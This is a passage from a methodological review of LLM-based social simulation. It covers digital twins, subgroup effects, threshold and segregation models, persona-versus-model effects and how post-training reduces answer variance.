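The 0.85 correlation may also come partly from predicting which experiments have large effects, but a health agency choosing a message needs to compare messages for the same purpose. Megastudies are closer to that choice because they test many interventions against one outcome. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

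Field experiments measure what people do in everyday settings rather than what they say in a survey. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments. The predictions were 78 per cent accurate overall, but were less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. How impressive 78 per cent is depends on how often a simple guess, such as "the intervention helps", would have been right.

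### What an average effect leaves open

Suppose a message raises average support for a policy by 2 points. The support scores are consistent with everyone gaining 2 points, but also with half gaining 10 while the other half lost 6.

| | Without the message | With it, if everyone gains 2 | With it, if half gain 10 and half lose 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the population | 42 | 44 | 52 |
| Second half of the population | 50 | 52 | 44 |

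In both cases the average rises from 46 to 48, and the people who read the message are evenly split between scores of 44 and 52. Each participant is in only one condition, so even an experiment with a million people could not distinguish the two cases from these scores alone. (Asking everyone for a score beforehand would distinguish them here.)

This is the problem of margins and cells that W. S. Robinson described for census data. The two conditions supply the margins, but finding individual effects requires knowing each person's score both with and without the message. The bounds of Duncan and Davis also apply. If 50 per cent of people support a policy without the message and 60 per cent support it with the message, the message may have led between 10 and 50 per cent of people to start supporting the policy and between 0 and 40 per cent to stop.

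A simulated respondent can answer in both conditions, so the researcher can calculate an "effect" for each one. The researcher can't check those numbers directly against any human record. They may also look uniform only because the simulation lacks variation. A model that gives each persona a typical answer, and adds 2 points whenever the prompt includes the message, will show everyone gaining 2 points whichever column of the table is true.

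### Digital twins in classic experiments

Researchers can at least test whether a simulation identifies the people who score above or below the average for their condition. Steven Wang and three co-authors did this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, using the published twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants. GPT-4.1-mini had answered as each person from a written profile that left out the answer to be predicted. The researchers reconstructed 12 comparisons between two conditions, mostly from well-known experiments on errors of judgement. For each comparison, they calculated

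ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

where Y is the person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's answer and T is the condition. This is a within-group correlation, with the two conditions as the groups. It can be far lower than the correlation across everyone. One experiment compared the price at which people would sell something with the price they would pay for it. If the two conditions were equally large, Robinson's equation gives a correlation of about 0.41 between all the human and twin answers pooled together, of which 0.36 comes from the difference between conditions. Within conditions, the correlation was only 0.07.

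The table shows five of the 12 comparisons. The effects are in standard deviations of the answers within conditions.

| Experiment | Human effect | Twin effect | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same options as gains or losses) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.003 |
| Selling price against buying price | 1.682 | 1.351 | 0.072 |
| Anchoring (an arbitrary number shown first) | 0.925 | 0.119 | −0.008 |
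| Proportion dominance (proportions outweigh totals) | 0.224 | −0.040 | 0.260 |
| Sunk cost (money already spent) | −0.620 | 0.908 | 0.000 |

In the framing experiment, the twins' average effect was close to the human one, but their responses did not predict who departed from the average. The median correlation was 0.028, and only two of the 12 correlations exceeded 0.10. Proportion dominance had the highest correlation but an average effect in the wrong direction. Accuracy about the average effect therefore does not establish accuracy about individuals, or vice versa.

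Twins reproduced the average human effect in only a minority of these experiments, although the paper concludes that they "can reproduce average human effects". The twin effect had the right direction in seven of the 12 experiments, the wrong direction in four, and was zero in one. It was within 25% of the size of the human effect only in the framing and price experiments. Across the 11 experiments where both effects are defined, the human and twin effects correlate at about 0.29, compared with 0.85 in the survey experiments. The 0.29 is very rough because it rests on so few pairs, and the survey experiments tested different effects with different models. Even the matches in size need caution, because the paper divides human effects by the spread of human responses and twin effects by the spread of twin responses. If twins' responses vary half as much as people's, the same raw effect looks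 twice as large in twins.

An earlier study by the researchers who built Twin-2K-500 reached a similar result. According to Peng and colleagues, it found that the twins replicated only about half of the effects tested, even though the model's training data may have included descriptions of the experiments. Both results come from the same dataset, so they are not independent evidence.

The low correlations may arise partly because the profiles contain little information about how people respond in such experiments. The paper therefore includes a second test on a subject where a known attribute should matter. In a survey of 1,056 American partisans, Democrats and Republicans each overestimated the other side's hostility, by 24 to 38 points on four measures. The paper analyses these results in the same way as the effects of an intervention, although they are differences between groups in a survey.

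| Model | Average error in the four gaps (points) | Average correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.8 | 0.187 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.017 |

The correlations are higher than in most of the classic experiments but still modest. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.8 distinguished individuals about equally well, but GPT-4.1-mini's error in the averages was almost three times Qwen's. Even Qwen's error was about half the average human gap of 30 points. The researchers call this a favourable test because party identity bears directly on the answers. It was less favourable than that suggests, because they calculated the correlations within each party, so knowing someone's party could not raise them.

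A twin can also predict who scores high without predicting who gains. Suppose that, in the invented example above, a twin correctly predicts everyone's score without the message and adds 2 to each to predict the score with it. If everyone does gain 2, the correlation between predicted and actual scores is 1 in both conditions. If half gain 10 and half lose 6, the correlation is 1 without the message, −1 with it, and zero when the two conditions are pooled. Reporting the correlation separately for each condition would reveal the difference and requires no additional data.

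### Effects in subgroups

Nobody can observe an individual effect directly, but an experiment can estimate the average effect among women, Republicans or people over 60. There is less evidence on whether simulations recover these subgroup effects than on whether they recover overall averages. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions in the 70 experiments were broadly accurate across demographic groups, and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

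Accuracy within each group does not show that the model can tell groups apart. Here are invented effects from three experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect among Democrats | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Actual effect among Republicans | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Predicted effect for both | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The predictions correlate perfectly with the actual effects in each party. But they show no difference between the parties, when in fact the first message works better on Republicans and the third on Democrats. To detect this error, a researcher has to compare the predicted and actual *differences* between subgroup effects.

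Models seem to reproduce interactions, which are differences between two effects, less well than main effects. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, the model recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. This is indirect evidence about subgroups, because an interaction can also be between two experimental treatments. Interactions are also harder to measure in human experiments. When a sample is split into two equal subgroups, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Some of the failures may therefore come from noise in the original experiments.

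Simulations could also exaggerate subgroup effects. As the comparisons with real surveys showed, models often answer according to the demographic label in the prompt. A model that does this might predict that a message persuades one party and backfires with the other because that is the stereotype. Experiments may be less affected than surveys, since an exaggerated difference in opinion between groups cancels out if it is the same in both conditions.

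Human data on the whole population may help a model estimate subgroups. In weekly American polls, Bang and colleagues found that the best model's estimate for a subgroup was as informative as 27 respondents from that group. When the prompt included the result for the whole population, the estimate was as informative as 163 respondents. An experimenter could try the same approach by measuring the average effect in people and asking a model how the effect varies among groups. However, the polls measured opinions, so the improvement may not carry over to effects.

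### When the average is enough

Many policy questions can be answered with averages alone. A health agency that will send one leaflet to every household wants the leaflet with the largest average effect, and knowing which households respond most would not change its choice. Simulation can help the agency reduce fifty drafts to five, which it then tests on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploratory uses of simulation from confirmatory ones, where a claim about a causal effect needs support from human data. Ranking messages also has harmful uses. Bickley notes that the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

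The evidence does not support sending different leaflets to different people based on their simulated reactions, because doing so requires knowing who benefits. Suchecki and Florès make a similar distinction for surveys. They accept using simulated respondents to compare broad segments of a population, but not to study differences within a segment. The agency also cannot infer from uniformly positive simulated effects that a leaflet helps everyone or harms no one. A positive average effect is not enough to justify sending a message that seriously harms some people, such as one that leads some patients to stop taking their medicine.

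The average effect can also change when an agency applies the policy elsewhere. In the invented example, half the population gains 10 points and half loses 6, for an average gain of 2. In a city where 70 per cent of people belong to the group that loses, the same message lowers average support by 1.2 points. Even an agency interested only in the average would therefore need to know who gains and who loses, or run a new experiment in that city.

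## Simulated societies in which agents interact

In the simulations described so far, each simulated respondent answers alone, and the researcher averages or correlates the answers. One respondent in a sample of 1,000 can move an average by no more than a thousandth of the scale. Other researchers let simulated people, which they call agents, respond to one another. In a typical social network simulation, each agent has a persona and a record of what it has done. In every round, some agents receive a list of recent posts and write a post, comment or do nothing. What they write becomes part of what other agents read in the next round. The researcher may want to know how far a rumour spreads or whether the group splits into camps. These outcomes are not averages of separate answers, and a single agent can change them completely.

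### One threshold in a hundred

Granovetter (1978) gave the classic demonstration in a sociology paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

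If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but one rioter is not enough to make anyone else join, so the riot ends there. If everyone has the average threshold, nobody breaks a window.

| Crowd | Average threshold | Standard deviation | Rioters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0, 1, 2, … 99 | 49.50 | 28.87 | 100 |
| The same, with one threshold changed from 1 to 2 | 49.51 | 28.85 | 1 |
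| Everyone at the average | 49.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first two crowds have almost the same average and spread, so a simulation could pass checks on both and still get the outcome wrong. Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", which is Robinson's warning applied to events instead of correlations.

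The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting after t rounds and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and changed only the standard deviation. The number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2. The table gives the results of his equation for several values.

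| Standard deviation of thresholds (average 25) | Final number of rioters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 0 |
| 11.8 | about 3 |
| 12.2 | about 6 |
| 15 | nearly 100 |

Suppose the thresholds of real people have a standard deviation of 15. A simulation gets the average threshold right, but its variance is only 0.62 times the real variance, which is the average ratio for GPT-5-mini's answers to the European attitude questions. The simulated standard deviation is then 11.8. Nearly everyone in the real crowd riots, compared with about three people in the simulation. Attitudes are not thresholds, so this only illustrates how much losing that much variance could matter.

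Noise can cause the opposite error. If real thresholds had a standard deviation of 10, there would be no riot, but a simulation whose noise raised the standard deviation to 15 would produce one. Noise can also build up over time instead of averaging out. An agent that has a 1 per cent chance of joining by accident in each round, and never leaves, has a 63 per cent chance of joining within 100 rounds.

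Granovetter also describes an early attempt to forecast such a process from data on real people. David Dozier studied when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to fit regressions that predicted each woman's threshold, then forecast adoption in the other five from the predicted thresholds. When the regressions explained less than half the variance in thresholds, the forecasts were worse than those of ordinary regression without thresholds. When they explained more than half, the forecasts became much better. Granovetter cautions that Dozier could not have measured some of the predictors in advance, so the exact cut-off deserves little weight. But the result fits the theory, because regression predictions vary less than the real thresholds. The attributes in the European personas explained only 19 per cent of the variance in people's attitudes.

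Even the right distribution of thresholds does not determine what one crowd will do. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a large population with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, about 37 per cent of them contain nobody willing to start. Another 14 per cent contain one person who will start and nobody who will join a lone rioter. About half of the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, although they all come from the same population. A simulation may thus reproduce a single historical event by luck, or fail to reproduce it despite being a good model of the population. Friendships also affect the outcome. When Granovetter's team gave friends more influence than strangers in the crowd where everyone had rioted, the most common result became a single rioter.

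### Segregation with and without variation

Some collective patterns arise even when everyone has the same preferences. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, placed 70 people from two equally large groups in a row, in random order. Everyone wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be from their own group, and anyone dissatisfied moved to the nearest place that met this demand. After two rounds everyone was satisfied, but 81.5 per cent of neighbours were from the same group, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbours from the other group. A row in which the two groups alternated would also have satisfied everyone. The sequence of moves produced more segregation than anyone had wanted.

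Wu and colleagues see too little variation as the main limit on simulated societies, but they use Schelling's model as an example of a pattern that can emerge despite it. They cite a simulation with language models in which segregation also emerged among fairly similar agents.

But the same article by Schelling contains a model in which variation in people's tolerance determines the outcome. Everyone wants to live in the same neighbourhood, but each person has a limit on how many members of the other group they will accept for each member of their own. Suppose each group has 100 people, with limits spread evenly from 0 to 2.5 and averaging 1.25. Schelling's analysis implies that no mixture is stable. The least tolerant members of both groups leave first. Once one group has lost slightly more members than the other, its remaining members are more outnumbered, so more of them leave, until none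 are left.

If everyone instead has the average limit of 1.25, all 200 people can live together, and the population stays mixed even if 20 members of one group leave. The varied population becomes segregated in this case, so a researcher cannot assume that agents that vary too little are safe to use in every study of segregation.

### From the representative agent to the "average persona"

Many models of whole economies treat all consumers as one "representative" individual whose choices equal their combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, objected that even if such an individual matches an economy today, it may respond to a change in policy differently from the people it represents. For example, a limit on how much investors can borrow to buy shares affects only some of them, so an individual constructed to match the market before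 the limit may no longer match it afterwards. Kirman also describes a case in which the representative individual prefers one of two situations although every person it represents prefers the other.

Jackson and Yariv later showed, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, that a representative agent can have the same kind of preferences as the people it stands for only under very restrictive conditions. In particular, each extra unit a person receives must add as much satisfaction as the last, which excludes the common assumption that it adds less.

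A simulated society, unlike these models, contains many interacting agents, but it has a similar weakness if they all behave in much the same way. Wu and colleagues argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona", partly because their training rewards common responses. They distinguish simulations whose agents vary too little but match people's average behaviour from those that also get the average wrong. The second kind may be of no use for studying that population.

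Their example of the first case is a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People often choose 50 (the middle of the range), 33 (two-thirds of 50) or 66 (two-thirds of 100). GPT-4 reproduced these three peaks but chose the numbers between them much less often than people did. The winning number depends only on the average guess, so it can still be predicted correctly without the missing answers if the average is right. The missing answers do matter when estimating what share of people choose 33.

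From such cases Wu and colleagues derive a rule for the claims that a simulation with too little variance can support:

| Claim | Example | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative, about the group | Guesses cluster at a few numbers | Yes, if the average behaviour matches |
| Quantitative, about the group | A quarter of players choose 33 | Not reliably |
| About particular agents | This player chose 33 after reasoning about the others | No |

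The rule has exceptions. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues list questions for which such simulations may be unsuitable altogether, including questions about tipping points, outcomes that depend on who acts first, and the influence of small minorities. To recognise such questions, they suggest researchers ask whether they could still answer the question after replacing every agent with the population average.

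### What 21 studies checked

To compare these standards with practice, Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, chosen from leading AI conferences and highly cited work. Fourteen studies compared their results with evidence about people, although two of those used only findings from earlier literature. All 14 checked average behaviour, but only nine checked variance. Seven of the nine found less variance than among people. One of the other two did not compare its variance directly with human data.

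Even with about a million simulated users, one study of a social network found too little variation. Its agents also conformed to one another more than people do. This is an error in how agents respond to others, so a researcher who surveyed the agents one at a time could miss it.

Eighteen of the 21 studies made only qualitative claims about groups, which Wu and colleagues find encouraging. The other three made quantitative claims, and all three had human data for comparison. But of the nine studies whose questions depend most on variation, such as how opinions polarise or when a market tips, five did not check the variance and two found it too low. Six of these seven made only qualitative claims, so they count as suitably cautious, although nothing shows that their agents varied enough to answer the question.

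The review is small, and deciding how much variation a question requires took judgement. The papers it covers were accepted at selective conferences or cited many times, so we cannot infer from it how careful the average simulation study is.

### Are qualitative claims safe?

Whether a riot happens is a qualitative question about a group, and in Granovetter's example the answer depends entirely on the spread of thresholds. Wu and colleagues' exception for tipping points covers this example only if the researcher already knows that there is a tipping point, and a simulation with too little variation may hide it. A researcher who simulated the crowd with a threshold standard deviation of 7.5 would see 100 calm people and have no reason to suspect that a slightly more varied crowd would riot.

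The suggested test can fail for the same reason. If we replace everyone in the crowd with the average person, we still get an answer about whether they riot, but it is wrong. Schelling's neighbourhood is a harder case for the rule, because Wu and colleagues say that agents who vary little may be enough for asking whether a system can reach a particular state. Whether a stable mixed neighbourhood can exist is such a question, and a population of average people leads to the opposite answer from a varied one.

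A better test is to change the spread of the agents' behaviour deliberately and see whether the outcome changes. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, any standard deviation from 0 to about 12 produces a small riot or none, while any from 13 to 30 produces a riot that nearly everyone joins. A qualitative claim holds despite a large error in variance if all plausible spreads fall on the same side of this jump. Otherwise, the researcher needs human data on the spread before making any claim about the outcome. Of the 21 studies, 20 tested whether their results held when they changed something, such as the prompt, the model or a setting, but nine of those varied only one factor.

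A correct collective outcome also doesn't establish why it occurred. Schelling repeated his segregation experiment on a grid with two different motives. When people wanted at least half of their neighbours to be from their own group, between 80 and 83 per cent ended up being from it. When they wanted three neighbours out of eight to be from their own group and did not care about the rest, the figure was just over 75 per cent, and the maps looked much alike. Someone who saw only the map could not tell whether people were avoiding the other group or seeking out their own. A policy that reassured people about becoming a minority might help in the first case but not the second. The same problem arises when a simulated society reproduces a real pattern of segregation. Asking the agents for their reasons doesn't solve it, because their explanations come from the model that the researcher is trying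 to validate.

Wu and colleagues point out that agents may not keep to their personas over many rounds. If an influential agent gradually loses its persona, the opinions of the whole group may shift, and a researcher could mistake the shift for a social process.

### Base models and personas in mixed populations

The choice of language model can also change a qualitative result. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and another in which models never cooperated again after being betrayed. In the first study, the newer Llama 3 was much more exploitative than Llama 2. The studies also differed in their prompts and game details, so the choice of model may not explain the whole disagreement.

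Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, separated the two influences directly in a small social network where different base models (the underlying language models) ran different agents. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, and consisted of a name, a short biography and some earlier posts. They used five downloadable models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, two to four at a time. They rotated the models among the personas, so that the same persona ran on different models, and limited how much each model could post. They then measured how many comments each agent received per post.

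Two models consistently affected how many comments agents received. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in 94 per cent of the two- and three-model runs that included it, and received 1.42 times their proportional share. Magistral-Small had the opposite effect. With everything else in the network held fixed, the same persona averaged 8.9 comments per post when it ran on Magistral and 11.5 on gpt-oss.

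| Models in the network | Variance in comments per post explained by the base model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

When Roytburg and Ippolito predicted data they had left out of the fitting, the contrast with four models was even greater. The base model explained 32 per cent of the variance, while predictions based on the persona were worse than predicting the average for everyone.

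However, the shares depend heavily on which models take part. Without the runs that included GLM-4, the base model explained only 2.3 per cent of the variance in two-model networks, and the persona explained 13.3 per cent. Without Magistral, the base model's share was 25.2 per cent. All the four-model runs used the same four models, including gpt-oss and Magistral, so the rise from 10 to 32 per cent may be due as much to that selection as to the number of models. The evidence is strong that some models attract more attention than others whatever their persona, but it does not establish that the base model generally matters more than the persona.

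The effect seems to work through writing style. A simple classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in a text identified the model that wrote it 92 per cent of the time and the persona 33 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing the persona at random. Once Roytburg and Ippolito accounted for the style and length of the posts, knowing the model or the persona added almost nothing to their predictions of engagement.

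This study has no human benchmark. The personas describe AI agents, and nobody knows how much of the variation in comments the personas should explain. The results still matter for anyone who mixes several models to make a simulated society more varied. Some of the added variation will come from differences between models that don't correspond to differences between people. Such a society could have the right total variance while its agents still give the most attention to whichever personas run on the most engaging model.

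### The optimistic case

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, list five faults in simulations that they consider serious but tractable. Simulations lack human diversity, misrepresent particular groups, tend to be too agreeable, may reach human-like results by mechanisms unlike those in people, and may fail in situations unlike those already studied. As an example of missing diversity, they cite a game in which each player requests and receives 11 to 20 points, plus 20 more for requesting exactly one fewer than the opponent. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people chose a much wider range, with a median of 17.

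Their case for optimism is that most studies have used only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy, and that models are improving quickly. They recommend giving models richer information about each person, such as the interviews that Park's team used, and training them on social science data. They think researchers can already use simulations cautiously in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

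The main results that Anthis and colleagues cite in support include the 70 survey experiments and the simulations built from interviews. Both test how well a model predicts the answers of people who respond separately. They are evidence that the individual agents in a simulated society can improve, but they don't test what happens when agents influence one another. Excessive agreeableness could be a much larger problem when agents interact, because an agent that agrees too readily with a questionnaire distorts one answer, while a group of such agents may reach a consensus that people would not have reached.

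The most direct evidence for the optimists comes from experiments by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025). According to Wu and colleagues, these showed that populations of language-model agents can develop shared conventions and collective biases that nobody programmed, without central control. But they argue that the conventions may reflect regularities in the models' training data instead of the processes by which people form conventions. They note elsewhere that when identical agents imitate one another, the group predictably reaches consensus. Agreement on a convention is therefore weak evidence that the agents differ from one another, or respond to one another, as people do.

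The argument for exploratory use also has a gap. Anthis and colleagues accept false positives because a later study with people can expose them, but a simulation with too little variation may produce false negatives. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, average agents would never start the riot, so a researcher exploring what might happen would have no reason to investigate the possibility of one. The researcher therefore has to supply the missing variation, for example by adding a few agents that act first and others that follow easily. If a cascade then appears for only some mixtures, the next step is to measure how many people of each kind there are.

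## Why variation goes missing, and attempts to restore or correct it

A researcher who adds unusual agents by hand has to guess at the variation the model fails to supply. Recent experiments have traced much of this failure to particular stages of training, which helps explain why some remedies work and others only add noise.

### What training does to the spread

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) suggests that uniform answers may come from strong patterns in the text a model learns from, or from the later training that makes it a helpful assistant. Learning from text produces a base model, which can only continue a text. In principle, this stage should preserve variation. If 70 per cent of texts continue one way and 30 per cent another, a base model gets its best training score by predicting those same proportions. Variation can still go missing if some kinds of people write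 less than others, or if the researcher keeps only the most likely answer.

Later training, called post-training, often scores each answer separately, which favours giving the same answer every time. Suppose 70 per cent of raters want answer A and 30 per cent want B. A model that always gives A pleases 70 per cent of them, while one that gives A and B in those proportions pleases an average of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent.

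Two studies measured the effect stage by stage. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had successive versions of one model answer World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose options at random with stated probabilities. They measured error as the share of choices that would have to move to another option to match those probabilities.

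| Training completed | Exact matches (Ziaei) | Simulated/human standard deviation (Ziaei) | Sampling error (Jang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 24% |
| Plus instruction tuning (imitating model answers) | 51.2% | 0.59 | 32% |
| Plus preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 41% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 44% |

In Ziaei's test, instruction tuning removed half the spread and preference tuning restored a little of it, whereas in Jang and colleagues' test every stage made the problem worse. The studies used different models and measured different kinds of variation. Ziaei always took the most likely answer, so all the spread came from differences between personas. Jang and colleagues repeated identical prompts, so their spread came from randomness in the answers to the same prompt. The ratio of 1.22 for Ziaei's base model is therefore not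 evidence that it reproduced the differences among people with the same profile. The base model reacted too strongly to the prompts, and its average error was larger than that of the later versions.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether any further training would have the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on ordinary text and code had a sampling error of 17 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the base model and 54 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. When they added only a fraction of the instruction-tuning change to a base model's parameters, larger fractions produced larger errors. This is good evidence that instruction tuning causes the loss, at least in models of seven or eight billion parameters.

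Base models are not an easy remedy. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that they gave many more invalid answers than tuned models did. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. The base models' simulated answers were closer to the human distributions in every case, with average errors of 25 to 27 per cent against 37 to 46 per cent, but giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 27 per cent. The base models also better preserved the pattern of differences between groups. They shrank those differences to about 70 per cent of their human size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

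### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Post-training damages a model's ability to choose at random much more than its ability to describe a distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they asked it to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A all 200 times, although it could state the correct probabilities when asked.

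Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, cannot repair this. A model gives each option a score, and

probability of A / probability of B = exp((score of A − score of B) / temperature)

A 70/30 split needs an exponent (the difference in scores divided by the temperature) of about 0.85. On some targets the scores differed by more than 14, so at the usual temperature of 1 the model would choose B about once in a million calls. Restoring the split would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

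The same problem appears in simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 per cent of the persona and question combinations they tested. Across 100 Pew questions, adding up the personas' answers gave an error of 46 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when the model was asked once, directly, for the distribution of answers in the whole population. Matching the personas to real respondents did not help. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-training improved direct estimates in two of their three pairs of models, even though it made the simulated answers worse.

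To estimate a population percentage, it is usually better to ask the model for the distribution of answers than to simulate people. But this gives only the margins, meaning a separate distribution for each question. A researcher could draw individual answers from these distributions and get a realistic spread on every question. If the draws are separate for each question, however, the results will have the right variance but no correlation between answers within profiles, as with the simulator with random noise.

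### Low variance is not universal

Some tests find too little variation on every question. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers varied less than human ones on all 27 World Values Survey questions, with about 24 per cent of the human variance. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports more mixed results. Three models used six characteristics, such as age and party, to predict how 340 General Social Survey respondents had answered two questions about vaccines. The table compares the models' variance ratios with those of a regression on the same six characteristics.

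| | Vaccines are safe | Confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Regression | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Claude's variance ratio was high because it predicted that 34 per cent of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 per cent did. Gemini's ratio of 0.91 was close to 1, but it placed only 1 per cent of people in the neutral category, which 26 per cent had chosen. A predicted distribution can therefore be badly wrong even when its variance ratio is near 1.

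The regression lost variance too, as statistical predictions tend to. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found the same in a Taiwanese election survey. On average, the standard deviations of the three language models' answers were between 0.67 and 0.85 times those of the real answers. The figure for a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, was 0.72. This comparison favored the language models, because each prompt included the real distribution of answers in the population. Removing the models' safety training had very different effects in different model families, so safety training does not explain low variance in general.

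### When agreement and distribution pull apart

Huang and Lee mainly found that a prompt can raise agreement with individuals while making the overall distribution less accurate. They compared a casual prompt with a formal one that listed the profile as labelled fields, and also varied where party identification appeared in the profile. With Claude, the formal prompt raised agreement on the oversight question but moved the distribution further from the human one.

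The conflict between accuracy and realistic spread, described earlier, suggests an explanation. But Huang and Lee trace part of the result to their measure of agreement, weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − MSE / (Var(Y) + Var(P) + (difference in averages)²)

Suppose real answers (Y) have a variance of 1, predictions (P) have a variance of 0.25, the averages are equal and the correlation is 0.4. The mean squared error (MSE) is 0.85 and κ is 0.32. Doubling every prediction's distance from the average raises the MSE to 1.2, but κ also rises, to 0.40. Spreading predictions out can therefore raise κ even when it makes them less accurate. Claude's agreement, averaged over the positions of party identification, rose in this way, while its squared error increased slightly.

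One comparison better fits the conflict between the two aims. With party identification last, the formal prompt reduced Claude's average error but worsened the distribution, although neither change was quite significant after correction for the number of tests. Such cases were rare, as 15 of the 17 clear changes in distributional fit were improvements and agreement rose in 23 of 24 comparisons. This fits the theory, because most of these predictions agreed with individuals less well than the regression's did, so they were not yet near the limit where greater accuracy must reduce realism.

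### Richer personas

Longer descriptions could restore variation by giving the model more details that distinguish one person from another. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* tested this with SCOPE, a two-hour questionnaire of 141 items that 124 Americans completed. The researchers built personas from some of the answers and had seven models predict other answers. GPT-4o's results follow.

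| Information in the persona | Correlation with the person | Exact matches | Excess demographic clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 20.5% | – |
| Demographics | 0.624 | 35.1% | +101% |
| Demographics and personal narratives | 0.642 | 37.7% | +8% |
| Demographics, narratives, personality and social behaviour | 0.667 | 39.7% | −6% |
| Narratives and personality only | 0.658 | 39.7% | −56% |

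The correlations are calculated across questions for each person, so a model with no persona can still reach 0.448. The last column is more useful here. Among real people, demographic similarity explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in how similar their answers were. With demographic personas, the correlation between demographic similarity and answer similarity was twice the human level, and with the fullest personas it was close to that level. Richer personas corrected one kind of stereotyping, but none of these measures shows whether the answers varied as much as people's do.

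In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) isolated individual differences by subtracting the average answer to each question. In the 19-study project on digital twins described earlier, GPT-4.1's predictions then explained 0.1 per cent of the remaining human variance with an empty persona, 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with the person's full record. These gains vanished when the researchers reassigned the predictions to other people, so they reflect real information about individuals. A regression on the same records explained 9 per cent, but it had the advantage of using other participants' answers to each question.

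Most of the unexplained variation reflected lasting differences in how people answered. When participants from the same pool answered some questions twice, 61 per cent of the variance around the question averages persisted. Nearly all of this lasting variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might trust doctors more than most people do but trust hospitals less. Language models recovered about a tenth of this variation, while the person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

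### More randomness and varied prompts

Raising the temperature restores very little variation. When Ziaei increased it from 0 to 1 for a Tulu 3 model trained on survey answers, only 3.7 per cent of the predictions changed, and the ratio of standard deviations moved from 0.50 to 0.51. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 for their post-trained models, but the wording was still 8 to 14 times as repetitive as that of the base models.

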